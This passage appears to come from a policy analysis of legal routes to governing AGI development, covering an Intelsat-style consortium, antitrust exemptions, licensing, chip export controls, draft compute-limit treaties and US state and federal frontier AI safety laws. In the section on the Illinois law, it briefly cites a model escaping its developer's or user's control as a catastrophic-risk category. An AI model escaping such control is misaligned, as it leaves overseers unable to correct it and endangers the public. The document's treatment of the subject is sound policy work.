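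Congress could appropriate the money or create a new Comsat to raise some of it from investors, and both options score 2. A new Comsat would reduce the burden on taxpayers, and its directors could include presidential appointees, as they did in the 1960s. But only countries can vote under the draft, so the new company would have to hold the American share on the government's behalf. Its investors would presumably want a return that made up for their lack of control.

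### Immunity from American courts

An organisation with half its computers in the United States would also need to know when people could sue it there. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, a president can give an international body the same immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have, if the United States belongs to the body under a treaty or an act of Congress. This takes an executive order, so it scores 1.

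In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by 7 to 1 that international organisations have only the immunity foreign governments have now, which generally doesn't cover commercial activity in the United States. For decades many lawyers had thought the organisations' immunity was almost complete, as it had been for foreign governments in 1945. Fishermen and farmers in India had sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, over pollution from a power station it had financed. They still lost later, because lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct in India.

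An AGI consortium would be in a weaker position than the lender. It would sell access to its models and run many of them from American data centres, so an American company harmed by a faulty model might well be able to sue. The Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can provide wider immunity. Congress would probably have to write that immunity into American law, a change that scores 2.

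Complete immunity would be a mistake unless the treaty gave outsiders another way to get compensation. AGI could cause far more damage than a satellite network, and a consortium with a monopoly would leave people with no competing supplier. Intelsat's permanent treaty required arbitration for disputes between members, but customers and bystanders who weren't members couldn't use it.

The 1945 Act also protects a designated organisation's property from search and confiscation. The other founders would want this protection most, because they fear that the United States might seize the data centres. But the Act lets the president revoke the designation at any time. The founders would therefore need the protection in the treaty itself, and even then a later Congress could override it in American courts.

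### Whether sharing would spread the technology

Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that AGI would have much greater military importance than communications satellites, which is a serious problem for the Intelsat model. The United States might not want to share the technology, and export controls could make sharing it illegal without a licence. Even Intelsat struggled to get technical information about military satellites because of American restrictions. More members would also mean more chances of theft, as with a CERN for AGI.

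Forethought's 2025 report proposes limiting the company's membership. The Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence, could share AI as well. Alternatively, a small group of founders could have full access to the technology and a larger group partial access. The report also suggests that AI might eventually help check that members aren't using shared models for military purposes, but the proposal doesn't rely on this.

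MacAskill's 2026 list goes beyond the safest version of that reply, because four of the nine founders are outside the intelligence alliance. He includes them for their influence over the chip supply. Their membership makes the project stronger but its secrets harder to keep. Dividing the encrypted weights would help, since no single founder could run the model from its own part, but it wouldn't protect the training methods, which researchers could remember and share when they return home.

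Intelsat deliberately spread technology among its members. They could use inventions from the work it paid for free of charge in the shared system, and access to the technology was one of the main reasons the Europeans joined. France and West Germany launched a regional satellite in 1974, and a European system was competing with Intelsat by the 1980s. The Europeans also had their own research programmes, so Intelsat wasn't solely responsible for this, but membership didn't stop them from becoming competitors.

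The negotiators of 1964 excluded rockets and launches from the rule on sharing inventions, because a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also deliver a nuclear warhead. Members could use the satellites without learning how to build the rockets. An AGI consortium could similarly offer access to models while keeping weights and training methods secret. This would protect the technology less well, because an AGI system could help its users build another AGI unless the consortium restricted what the system would do for them.

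## Stopping rival projects: antitrust, licences and a treaty ban

None of the schemes so far would stop others from building AGI. Even Intelsat's members only had to consult the assembly before building competing satellites. Bostrom doubts that any feasible CERN for AI would be big enough to gain a commanding lead, and he expects companies and powerful countries to keep their own projects. A scheme that depends on a monopoly, or even just a long lead, therefore needs separate rules to hold back its rivals.

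### Permission to merge

AGI Corp could remove an American competitor by buying it. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and buying both OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly would. Bostrom suggests the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against the company. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could do this by declining to sue, a step that scores 1 on the novelty scale.

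Their decision wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private companies, who can sue under the same Act. In 2019 a group of states sued to block the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, and they continued the case after the Justice Department accepted the deal. The states lost, but they delayed the merger for months.

Official support can also disappear. In 1919 the US Navy encouraged General Electric to buy the American arm of Marconi, a British radio company, and turn it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its main owners under antitrust law, and General Electric had to give up its stake.

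Congress could protect AGI Corp more reliably with a statute, which would score 2. In 1966 it exempted the merger of two professional football leagues from antitrust law. In 1973 it went further and passed a law that forced several bankrupt railroads to combine into a new company, Conrail. The Supreme Court allowed this because the owners could sue for compensation. Compensating the owners of a trillion-dollar AI company would cost much more.

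### Permission to slow down

AI companies might also want to coordinate without merging. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier.

A private agreement between AI companies to stop or delay their projects would be legally dangerous. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime for competitors to agree to limit output, with prison sentences of up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models would look much like a limit on output. Concern about safety would be a weak defence. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court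 held that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, protects some cooperation on research. If companies notify the government within 90 days of signing an agreement, a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover only actual losses rather than three times as much. Courts must also weigh the venture's benefits against its harms. Fourteen American chipmakers used the law for Sematech, a research consortium they founded in 1987. OpenAI and Anthropic could use it for a joint safety laboratory (a score of 0). But the law excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, so it wouldn't protect a pause.

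The companies could instead describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can reply quickly. In April 2020 it took less than a week to approve a plan by medical suppliers to cooperate during the pandemic. However, the reply, called a review letter, states only the department's current intentions. A later attorney general could change course, and a state or a customer could sue immediately.

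Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers companies the strongest existing protection from antitrust law. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Government officials then sponsor the talks and attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement that restricted competition less would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020, when it held a public meeting in May and had an agreement in force by August.

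Section 708 is one of the few permanent parts of the Act, so the companies could still use it if the temporary parts expired on 11 December. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to delay models that could attack power grids would fit it better than a general pause would. Either agreement would score 1 but would not bind a company that refused to join. The European Commission could also investigate the agreement under EU law, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

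If the companies want everyone to slow down, a safer option is to ask Congress for a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that competitors may lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

### A licence for one developer

Bostrom describes a more forceful law that would make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence, which only AGI Corp would receive. No federal law currently requires a licence to train an AI model, so Congress would have to create both the licensing requirement and AGI Corp's monopoly.

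The 1946 ban on private atomic work is the nearest precedent in purpose, but that monopoly belonged to the government. Louisiana gave a private company a monopoly in 1869, when it required all slaughtering in New Orleans to take place on the company's premises to protect public health. The Supreme Court upheld the law by 5 to 4. More recently, from the late 1960s until 2021, the federal government allowed only the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for research, and scientists complained for years about its quality.

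A single licence for AGI therefore scores 2. As a condition of the licence, Congress could require AGI Corp to sell other companies access to its models at regulated prices, just as the New Orleans company had to let any butcher use its slaughterhouse for a fixed fee. That would let software companies keep working, but it would do little for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose main business would become illegal. They would probably claim compensation for a regulatory taking, although owners rarely win those cases.

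The licence would also apply only in the United States. Bostrom suggests that the US government could press other governments to ban competing projects, or use its influence over the chip supply to hold those projects back.

### Chip controls in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has been tightening its rules on AI chips since October 2022. By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese company anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

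Chinese companies could still rent the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as data centres there sold computing power to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to prevent this and took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

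Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so a data centre in Malaysia may need American permission to take on a large Chinese customer.

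The legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau had advised that selling computing power was outside its rules, because the seller doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited these sales. The new rule scores 2 because it extends a known type of control, but a court could decide that Congress never authorised the extension.

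The new rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. Chip controls would be much less useful against a rival that could obtain the weights of a finished AGI.

Governments can relax export controls as easily as they tighten them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

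Congress may soon remove some of this discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared three bills in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the final version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation newer than the H200. It would also restrict remote access. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. The bill's original version instead gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could have vetoed such a resolution,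 so a ban in the statute is much stronger.

The Match Act would restrict chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies such as ASML. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking might be technically impossible, but at the end of November Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips.

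All three bills score 2. None would help AGI Corp against an American competitor, which could still buy the same chips. Foreign cooperation would also matter, because the Netherlands and Japan make much of the essential equipment. Bostrom suggests that the United States could reward countries that join its export restrictions by letting them buy AGI Corp's high-vote class C shares.

### Two draft treaties

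China could respond to chip controls by making more of its own chips. It would be legally bound not to build AGI only if it agreed to be, probably in a treaty. Forethought's draft would limit training outside a joint AGI project. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning everyone from building superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their ban could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

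| | Forethought | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leading countries | The United States and eight allies | The United States and China |
| Training a new model | Needs approval above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Needs approval above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, banned above 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Further training of an existing model | No separate limit | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Verification | Checks that a large model can't do much AI research | Inspectors, chip tracking and limits on research |
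| Enforcement | Exclusion from AI trade | Sanctions, then disruption of the project if necessary |

The 10<sup>24</sup> limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. People could keep using models like this, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without an exemption.

A company that wanted to train a model using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data centre and approve the training in writing. The company could use only methods on an approved list.

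Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so this rule would make secret violations of the ban very slow. But they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about two weeks, so the rule for smaller models would depend much more on people reporting their own work.

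### What arms control already provides

Scher and colleagues took much of their draft from earlier treaties. The preamble follows the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the surprise inspections come from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. There is also a precedent for a numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

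Taiwan couldn't easily join a treaty alongside China, but there is a precedent for covering it through a separate agreement. It isn't a party to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Permanent inspectors have worked before too. For 13 years under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors monitored one in Utah.

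These precedents have had problems. The 1974 treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted that it could verify Soviet tests. No country asked for a surprise inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The American law that implements the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which would be a serious loophole in an AI treaty.

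### A limit that gets weaker

A fixed limit on training computation would restrict capabilities less each year, unlike a fixed limit on nuclear yield in kilotons, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose an AI system that could design a biological weapon would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train when the treaty begins. That is ten times Forethought's limit. If nobody changes the limits, they lose force as follows:

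| Years later | Computation needed (FLOP) | Above 10<sup>27</sup>? | Above 10<sup>24</sup>? | Limit that would stay ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> | Yes | Yes | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Yes | Yes | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Yes | Yes | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | No | Yes | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
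| 9 | 5.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No | No | 5.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Under Forethought's draft, a company could train the system without approval after three years. The stricter ban would last until the ninth year. The rule on unmonitored chips would weaken at the same rate. To stay as strict after three years, it would have to cover anything with more than about 60 per cent of the speed of a single H100. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

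Both drafts allow changes to the limits. Forethought's draft doesn't list such changes among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently raise or lower the threshold alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. Under the other draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could veto every update and wait for the treaty to become looser.

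A better rule could follow the Montreal Protocol, which set a schedule of falling limits on the chemicals it controls and lets its members tighten those limits without ratifying a new treaty. An AI treaty could cut its threshold by two thirds every year unless both countries agreed otherwise. This rule would score 2, but the rate would be a guess. To match the limit to actual progress, officials would have to measure algorithmic improvements that companies and governments keep secret. No treaty has required anything similar, so a rule based on those measurements scores 3.

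Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The United States has restricted nuclear research, but a worldwide limit on which computing methods civilian scientists may study would be new. This limit also scores 3.

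### Checking what chips are doing

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, but counting AI chips wouldn't be enough to verify a treaty ban. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity use, satellite images and intelligence reports. The tracking in the Chip Security Act would help with new exports. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might report what kind of work the chips were doing, but nobody has yet developed a version that rival governments could trust.

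The inspectors would also see some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets. The draft bars them from removing data from the site, but an expert could remember a new training method. Verifying how chips are used scores 3, and it is the hardest part to replace, because without it, compliance with the training limits would rest mostly on promises.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

Scher and colleagues would let treaty members disrupt a dangerous project by other means if diplomacy and sanctions failed. But a treaty wouldn't make it legal to attack a country that hadn't joined, because the United Nations Charter overrides other treaties and allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Even if America and China supported an attack, Britain, France or Russia could veto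 its authorisation.

A member that wanted to leave would be at least as dangerous as a country that had never joined. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. An AI project could move much faster, because the country would already have the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six hours and 10<sup>27</sup> in about eight months.

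A long notice period would help only if inspectors stayed until it ended. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more according to Scher and colleagues. But they propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

| Way to restrain rivals | Grade | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Merger without federal opposition | 1 | Persuade the antitrust agencies not to sue |
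| Merger with full protection | 2 | Pass a statute |
| Joint safety laboratory | 0 | Notify the antitrust agencies |
| Coordinated slowdown | 1 | Reach an agreement under section 708 |
| Licence for one developer | 2 | Pass a statute |
| Tighter chip controls | 2 | Issue a rule or pass a statute |
| Treaty limit on training | 2 | Conclude a treaty |
| Limit that follows progress in algorithms | 3 | Agree on a way to measure progress |
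| Verification of chip use | 3 | Agree on new technology and inspections |
| Worldwide limits on AI research | 3 | Conclude a treaty and pass national laws |
| Force against a non-member | 1 | Obtain Security Council authorisation |

### Is one developer safer than several?

Bostrom takes no position on whether AGI should have one developer or many. If AGI is like earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. Several companies could also check one another's claims, and customers could switch if one company's model turned out to be unsafe. Forethought's note accepts that a centralised project could abuse its power and innovate less than regulated private companies.

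The main argument for a monopoly is that a developer with competitors close behind can't easily pause for three months to fix a dangerous model, because a less careful company may overtake it. Forethought thinks even a few extra months could be very valuable, and expects that a single project could protect its weights more easily.

This argument assumes that the monopolist would use the time. AGI Corp would still have shareholders waiting for profits, and an American monopoly might still be racing China. Bostrom accepts that China might be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental one than for an American company, but he thinks China is unlikely to do either at present.

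Scher and colleagues avoid choosing a monopolist by letting nobody build superintelligence. Their plan would delay any benefits of superintelligence and give two governments extensive powers to monitor computing and research. They reply that, without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. That is a good argument against giving AGI Corp an unconditional exclusive licence. At a minimum, the licence should let a regulator order a pause, since there would be no competitor to take advantage of it.

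## Safety laws already in force and whom they bind

No American regulator can yet stop a company from developing an AI model on the ground that it is too dangerous, as the Common Dreams article on AI share offerings points out. Existing American safety laws mostly require developers to write and publish safety plans and to report serious incidents. Legislators wrote these laws for private companies, so a government or treaty organisation that took over a model could escape most of the duties.

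### The rules in December 2026

The European and Californian laws already apply, while those of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027:

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
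| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same developers | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | September 2026 | None |

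The EU AI Act covers models that can do many different tasks. A provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk, so its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. A company with €50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market.

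California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee shows that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns.

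Illinois restored the audit requirement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

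The state laws make a company's own promises enforceable, but they set no minimum level of safety. A large developer can be fined for breaking its safety plan, but it can comply by writing a weak plan and following it. The fines are also tiny for a company as large as Anthropic.

### Who falls outside

All three state laws apply to any private-sector developer whose models people can use in those states, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. They apply whether or not the company is publicly traded. Its obligations do depend on revenue, and a start-up could spend billions on training before it had $500 million in sales. In Illinois, such a company would still have to report incidents, but the law's main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

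The Illinois law does not bind federal agencies. In the text the state senate passed, a developer must be a "person", which covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. Its definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, also excludes the federal government's lawful activity. Even without these clauses, the Constitution generally prevents a state from regulating a federal agency unless Congress consents.

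The state laws would still apply to a private contractor such as Anthropic if it trained a frontier model for the Pentagon, because it would still be a company training a frontier model. It could redact published documents to protect national security. But some duties might not survive a lawsuit. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that Arkansas couldn't make a contractor get a state licence before working on an air force base. Illinois will forbid large developers from operating a frontier model unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, and a court might consider that requirement too similar to a licence.

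A treaty organisation isn't a nongovernmental group either, so the Illinois law probably doesn't cover it. But if the organisation hired an AI company to build its model, as Forethought's draft treaty proposes, the company's legal duties might still apply, unless the treaty gave the company immunity too.

The EU law is much wider, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities, agencies and other bodies. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them, but a model used by both the Pentagon and ordinary businesses in Europe would still be covered. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a research model built at a laboratory like CERN would be exempt until the laboratory sold or released it. Because the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market, it might not apply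 to a company that built AGI and used it only inside its American offices, though the state laws do cover risks from internal use.

### One model, three owners

Suppose that in 2028 someone trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and sells access to it in the United States and Europe. In the first version of the case, the developer is AGI Corp, with $10 billion in annual revenue. In the second, the US Energy Department trains the same model with its own staff, and in the third a treaty organisation does so in an American data centre. If the laws stay as they are, these duties apply:

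| Duty | AGI Corp | Energy Department | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it (states) | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Have a yearly independent audit (Illinois) | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Report serious incidents (states) | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Protect whistleblowers (states) | Yes | No, though federal law protects most of its staff | Doubtful |
| Test the model and reduce its risks (EU) | Yes | Yes, but a fine would be hard to collect | Yes, unless it has immunity |
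| Keep the promises in the White House accord | Only if it signed | No | No |

Only the European duties would still apply to the Energy Department, and it could avoid those by not offering the model in Europe. AGI Corp's duty to warn investors about risks would disappear because the department has no investors. A White House memorandum from April 2025 directs federal agencies to test AI before using it for important decisions, but it exempts national security systems, and a president can withdraw it at any time.

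If the treaty organisation's founding agreement gave it full immunity, California and New York couldn't enforce their laws against it. If it had only the usual immunity, those laws might apply when it sold access to the model. A state would then have to show that the organisation was a large developer, and contributions from member governments might not count as revenue in that test.

The legal duties attached to a model could also lapse when it changes owners. Illinois requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state would learn about a sale. But its law defines a developer as whoever trains the model. If the Energy Department bought AGI Corp's finished model, it wouldn't take on a developer's duties under the Illinois law. Even a private company that bought the model and ran it without further training could argue that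 it wasn't the developer.

### What would fill the gaps

Congress could let outsiders oversee a federal AGI project, as it has done for other dangerous federal work. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the Energy Department didn't have to pay Ohio's fines for past pollution violations at a uranium plant. Within six months Congress passed a law that let states fine federal agencies over hazardous waste. A similar law for frontier AI would score 2 on the novelty scale.

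For a secret laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would be a better model than state inspectors. Congress created the board in 1988 to review safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its staff can see classified information, but the energy secretary can reject its recommendations. A board would need more power to stop a training run. It would still score 2, because other regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can already shut down private facilities.

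An AGI consortium could copy ITER, whose treaty requires it to follow French nuclear safety law. In January 2022 the French regulator held up part of the reactor's assembly over safety concerns. A comparable clause would score 2. However, if half the data centres were in the United States, an American regulator could stop half the project on its own, and the other members might suspect it of political motives. They would probably prefer inspectors from several countries, whose powers the treaty would have to spell out.

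A legislature could easily fix the revenue tests by applying the strictest duties to any developer above a certain level of computation or spending, whether or not it had sales. This would score 2 as well, and it would cover a well-funded company with no product.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. It has two main tiers, both based on the previous three years:

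| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Safety plan, registration and a yearly audit | The same, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the safety plans. The verifiers would be federally licensed private organisations independent of the AI industry. They would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. Most violations could carry a penalty of $1 million a day.

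The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days if he made a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it as long as the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also bind the company's successors, so a developer couldn't escape it by selling the model to another firm.

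These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised safety orders, but it wouldn't protect AGI Corp from a president who gave a different reason, such as military need.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about a national AGI project, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. To count as a large developer, an organisation must have revenue as well as high spending, so a government laboratory that sold nothing would not qualify even if it spent $50 billion on AGI. The bill also does not specify how an emergency order would apply to a treaty organisation.

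Another flaw is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below it as training becomes more efficient. California's law has a similar problem. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a state agency can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. That would displace most of the state laws described above. Companies would have one set of rules, but if Congress later weakened those rules, states couldn't add their own.

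### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill went to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action. Like Sanders's bill, it will expire in January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is already rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

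Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. That seems achievable for a bill with Republican support. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, and that a September poll found 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

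Congress still hasn't agreed on the main points, including whether federal law should override state law. Some members want companies to keep a kill switch for use after a security breach. Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would make most of the schemes pointless if AGI counted as superintelligence. Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry and could veto a bill. A compromise on audits and incident reports therefore looks more likely than a law that lets an official stop training, although Trump could reject even the compromise.

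### Self-policing or binding law

Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Under the September accord, companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The practical argument for self-policing is that developers understand their models best and can change their precautions within days, while Congress is slow. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed tomorrow, the Commerce Department would have six months to write the first rules and companies would have a year to publish their plans. A leading company could release several models in that time. Trump also worries about losing ground to other countries and about the effect on the stock market.

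Not all the companies oppose legislation. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined it provision by provision. A company that already pays for careful testing has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its competitors do the same.

The case for binding law is that a company profits from releasing a model early, while much of the risk falls on other people. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are also becoming harder to oversee. Voluntary rules can be hard for outsiders to judge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the largest AI companies in August to clear up confusion about frontier regulation but kept the resulting rules private,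 which annoyed smaller labs.

A voluntary promise can have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety practices. But the company can avoid such action by publicly withdrawing the promise before breaking it.

Other industries suggest that self-policing works best with a strong regulator behind it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. They have good reason to cooperate because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close an unsafe plant. Aviation shows the danger of relying too much on the manufacturer. Regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The AI companies' auditors could find problems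 faster than a government office, but at present nobody can make the companies fix them.

Self-policing would be even weaker in a national project. Competitors, investors and state attorneys general watch private companies, but only the inspectors whom Congress and the president let in would watch a secret federal laboratory.

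## How much legal novelty slows adoption

In the first version of his paper, Bostrom writes that his investment model could begin immediately, whereas an international agency for AGI might take many years or decades. If AGI is only a few years away, that difference could determine which one to choose. But a treaty to create such an agency also needs the consent of several governments, and often a lot of public money, so the lack of a precedent may not be the reason it is slow.

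### How American states adopt new laws

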